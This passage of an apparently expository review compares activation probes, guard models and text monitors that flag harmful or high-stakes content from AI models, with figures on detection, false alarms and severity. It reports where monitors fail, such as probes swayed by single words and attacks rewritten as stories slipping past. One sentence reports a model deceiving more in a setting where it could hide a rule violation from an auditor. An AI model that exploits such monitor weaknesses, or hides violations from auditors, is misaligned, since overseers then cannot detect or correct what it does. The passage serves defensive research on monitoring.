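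The probe's main advantage is that it needs little compute. It uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion. The probe's figure excludes computing the activations, which the monitored model does anyway. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used improved the probe further.

At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe detected only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. Single words could also cause errors. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when the researchers removed "emergency". Phrases such as "responsible money laundering" lowered its readings.

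GPT-4o rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled ratings of 1 to 3 "low" and 8 to 10 "high", and discarded messages rated 4 to 7 from both the training and the test data. The AUROC therefore shows that the probe separates extremes, but not that a reading of 0.6 means higher stakes than a reading of 0.4. The readings also usually underestimated the probability that a message was labelled "high".

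High stakes are also a poor indicator of misconduct by the model. McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of the stakes with measures of deception by Llama-3.3-70B. Deception rose with the stakes in two sets of scenarios, had no clear relation to the stakes in two others, and fell in one where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor.

### Two kinds of harm in an agent's actions

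An agent can do harm even when every message in the conversation looks harmless. For example, a user might ask it to review an invoice, and it pays the invoice instead. The vendor and amount are right, but nobody authorised the payment. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, call this unsafe tool use and distinguish it from harmful content, which is visible in the text.

The researchers tested three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on pairs of agent records. In the pairs about unsafe tool use, the messages and final action were identical, and only the tool's description differed. One version omitted information the agent needed to use the tool safely. The guards' outputs ranked the unsafe record above the safe one no more often than chance. Yet a single direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly,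 and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the researchers made the same change to a tool the agent never used, the direction's accuracy fell to about chance, so it does more than detect an incomplete description.

The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were almost perpendicular. That alone is weak evidence that they measure different things, as with the probes for accuracy and stated confidence. But Jiao and Anderson also showed that estimates of each direction were stable across separate halves of the data, and that each direction ranked pairs of the other kind less accurately. An overseer who wants to know what sort of danger an agent poses should therefore keep the two readings separate.

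For a practical monitor, however, they combined both in one score and evaluated it with F1, which balances the share of alarms that are correct against the share of unsafe cases caught. They averaged F1 over the safe and unsafe classes. The results below are averages over six benchmarks, with the probes on Qwen3-4B.

| Monitor | Trained on part of every benchmark | Tested on benchmarks left out of training |
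|---|---|---|
| Best guard model, not retrained | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Probe combining several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The probes lose most of their advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks. They evidently learned a good deal about how each benchmark presents its unsafe cases, and a developer could not rely on that with a new kind of agent.

### Forecasting harm from the first token

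In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a response would be harmful from the activations just after its first token. Their method selects the most informative activation entries at each layer, groups entries that vary together, and passes the group averages to a small network. Three language models judged the finished responses, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed.

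On five benchmarks, F1 ranged from 64 to 79 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72 to 83 for Qwen3-8B. A text classifier trained on the first ten tokens scored 38 to 56, so the activations seem to contain more information than the opening words. When the researchers trained the method on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, average F1 fell to 42 to 59 for Llama and 59 to 72 for Qwen.

Some of these scores rest on very little evidence. The highest, 83.06 for Qwen on HarmEval, is exactly what a method would get on 94 responses if it caught the only harmful one and raised one false alarm. The paper's accuracies for other methods on the same test also fit a set of 94. Qwen rarely wrote harmful responses, which leaves few cases for testing a forecast.

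### Alarming words and harmful outcomes

A harm probe's score depends heavily on which harmless examples it has to reject. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained small networks on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 was 99 on direct requests from WildJailbreak but only 83 and 84 on two other collections. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that probes separated harmful prompts from obviously harmless ones best in early to middle layers, but needed much later layers when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. A researcher who uses easy examples to choose a layer may therefore be reading a surface cue.

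Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, designed a test that separates wording from consequences. Each request has a background sentence that sounds either alarming or innocent and a question whose answer would be either dangerous or harmless. They wrote all four combinations for each of 150 topics. The two mismatched combinations are the most informative, because a model that goes by wording will answer dangerous questions in innocent language and refuse harmless ones in alarming language.

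| Model | Dangerous requests in innocent language answered | Harmless requests in alarming language refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 17.2% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 68.6% | 18.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.4% | 9.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on wording. The table partly supports this, but its scores also depend on how readily each model refuses. A model that refused everything would score 0% and 100% regardless of wording. Comparing refusal rates for alarming and innocent versions of the same harmless question would isolate the effect of wording.

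These figures describe the models' answers. The same four combinations would also be a good test for a risk probe, whose reading should change with the question but not when only the background changes. A probe may well have trouble with this test, because *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that its harm probes lost much of their advantage over a word-based classifier on an independent set of prompts.

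### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini had to work on prompts of up to a million tokens. Averaging over so many tokens hid almost every attack, and training attention probes on long prompts was expensive. Their first alternative, MultiMax, takes the highest-scoring token for each of several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the results:

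score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is the activation for token j after a small network transforms it, and v_h contains the weights of head h. Harmless tokens can't dilute a maximum, so MultiMax missed only 0.4% of attacks in long prompts. But it raised false alarms on 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with 20 heads did so on 82%. Averaging within ten-token windows before taking the maximum gave a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

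The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for new probe designs. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap between an ordinary attention probe and the best performance they thought possible. Its designs also took maxima over tokens, which it had not been told to do. The table compares the resulting probes with Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. The last column is for attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

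| Classifier | Weighted error | Missed in multi-turn attacks | Missed in rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 20.9% | 33.9% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 2.5% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Ten-token window probe | 2.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.7% | 27.4% | 41.8% |

Sending only the probe's uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt. The researchers chose the uncertain range's two cut-offs separately on validation data, since the best range may not be centred on the probe's usual threshold. Sending more prompts to Flash reduced errors up to a point, then increased them. Combining the probe with Flash also worked better than combining it with the larger Pro at every cost.

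Google has deployed probes informed by this work, but Kramár and colleagues say determined attackers can still get past them. Their weighted error penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily and gives every attack in a test set the same weight, regardless of how much damage it could do.

### Text monitors are more accurate on equal terms

Studies often test probes and text monitors on different data, which makes the two methods hard to compare. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested both on the same responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They set each method's threshold on separate data so that 1% of safe responses would cause an alarm.

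| Monitor | AUROC | Actual false alarms | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.982 | 3.9% | 89.6% |
| Probe, highest rolling average | 0.971 | 6.8% | 92.8% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 0.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, a ready-made text monitor | 0.996 | 2.1% | 95.1% |

The probes' false-alarm rates were four to seven times the target because the scale of their scores had shifted between two sets of responses, even though the model was the same. The probes still needed far less compute, and the rolling probe worked well while a response was being written. It caught 91% of harmful responses, typically after a seventh of the text, and raised an alarm on 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 95%, and caught them sooner, but raised an alarm on 5.8% of safe responses.

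### A probability of harm is not a severity

All these monitors learn from yes-or-no labels. With enough data, a classifier trained on such labels approaches the probability that a request would receive the label "harmful". That probability can be perfectly calibrated and still be a poor guide to how bad the consequences would be:

| Request | Probability of harm | Severity if harmful | Expected harm |
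|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting poem about a classmate | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Ambiguous question about growing a dangerous bacterium | 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The severities are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A threshold of 0.5 flags the poem request and lets the bacterium request through, even though the expected harm of the bacterium request is about a hundred times as large. Rescaling the classifier's scores without changing their order can't fix this, because the poem would still score higher. A fix requires information about severity, which the labels didn't include.

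In practice, a classifier's score may still rise with severity. Suppose reviewers judge severity on a scale from 1 to 10, with random errors of about one point, and label a request harmful if they judge it above 5. A request with a true severity of 3 then gets the label 2% of the time, one with a severity of 5 half the time, one with a severity of 7 98% of the time, and one with a severity of 9 99.997% of the time. A score that matches these probabilities separates mild requests from moderate ones, but it barely distinguishes a 7 from a 9, even though differences at the severe end of the scale matter most.

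The meaning of the score also depends on how training treats the text before any harm appears. Cunningham and colleagues, in designing Anthropic's probes for harmful output, considered a harmless opening that could lead to either a harmful or a harmless exchange. A standard loss would push the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout the opening, which would be a forecast of how the exchange will end rather than a sign of moderately harmful text. Their loss gives such tokens almost no weight, so the score can stay low until harm appears.

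Papers sometimes use words that blur the difference between how often a concept accompanies harm and how severe that harm is. *TRACE* (2026) gives each concept in a model's activations a "harmfulness" score based on the share of responses containing it that are labelled "harmful". If 30% of all responses are harmful, a concept that occurs in 40 responses, 37 of them harmful, scores 0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1. A concept for petty insults and one for nerve agents would get the same score if they had the same counts. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own probes, which predict only binary labels, and say that real uses may need finer-grained scores.

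### Graded severity is almost untested

Researchers can label severity with ratings or pairwise comparisons. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, has two language models rate each hazard from 1 to 10. The models' rankings correlated at 0.94, and people agreed with the resulting order in 93% of 30 pairs. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) estimates a severity scale from comparisons between pairs of harms, and places four reference outcomes on it, from a ten-minute wait for an online service to a hundred deaths. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem that two people may give the same harm different ratings because they use the scale differently.

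OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades a model's responses on a four-level scale. A response is in the top level if the worst possible harm is severe, or if a moderate harm is likely. This is sensible for deciding which responses need attention, but an overseer could not use a probe trained on these levels to distinguish the two cases. The grades also come from a language model that reads the text, not from activations.

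Very few classifiers that read internal representations have been trained on severity. The closest published example, *Calling the Bluff* (2026), predicts the type and severity of harm in a dialogue as well as whether it is harmful. But it uses a separate text encoder, so it doesn't show that a chat model's own activations contain a graded estimate of harm. No one appears to have published a test of whether a probe on the monitored model's activations can measure severity to within a known error.

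Such a test would take little work. McKenzie and colleagues already have stakes ratings from 1 to 10, so a researcher could restore the discarded mid-range examples, train a ridge probe on the ratings and report its average error in points. That error could be compared with the average disagreement between their human raters, which was 1.7 points, and between the raters and GPT-4o, which was 1.6. The most informative check would use only requests that everyone labels harmful. If a probe's readings still ranked these requests by severity, they would contain information that the yes-or-no label lacks.
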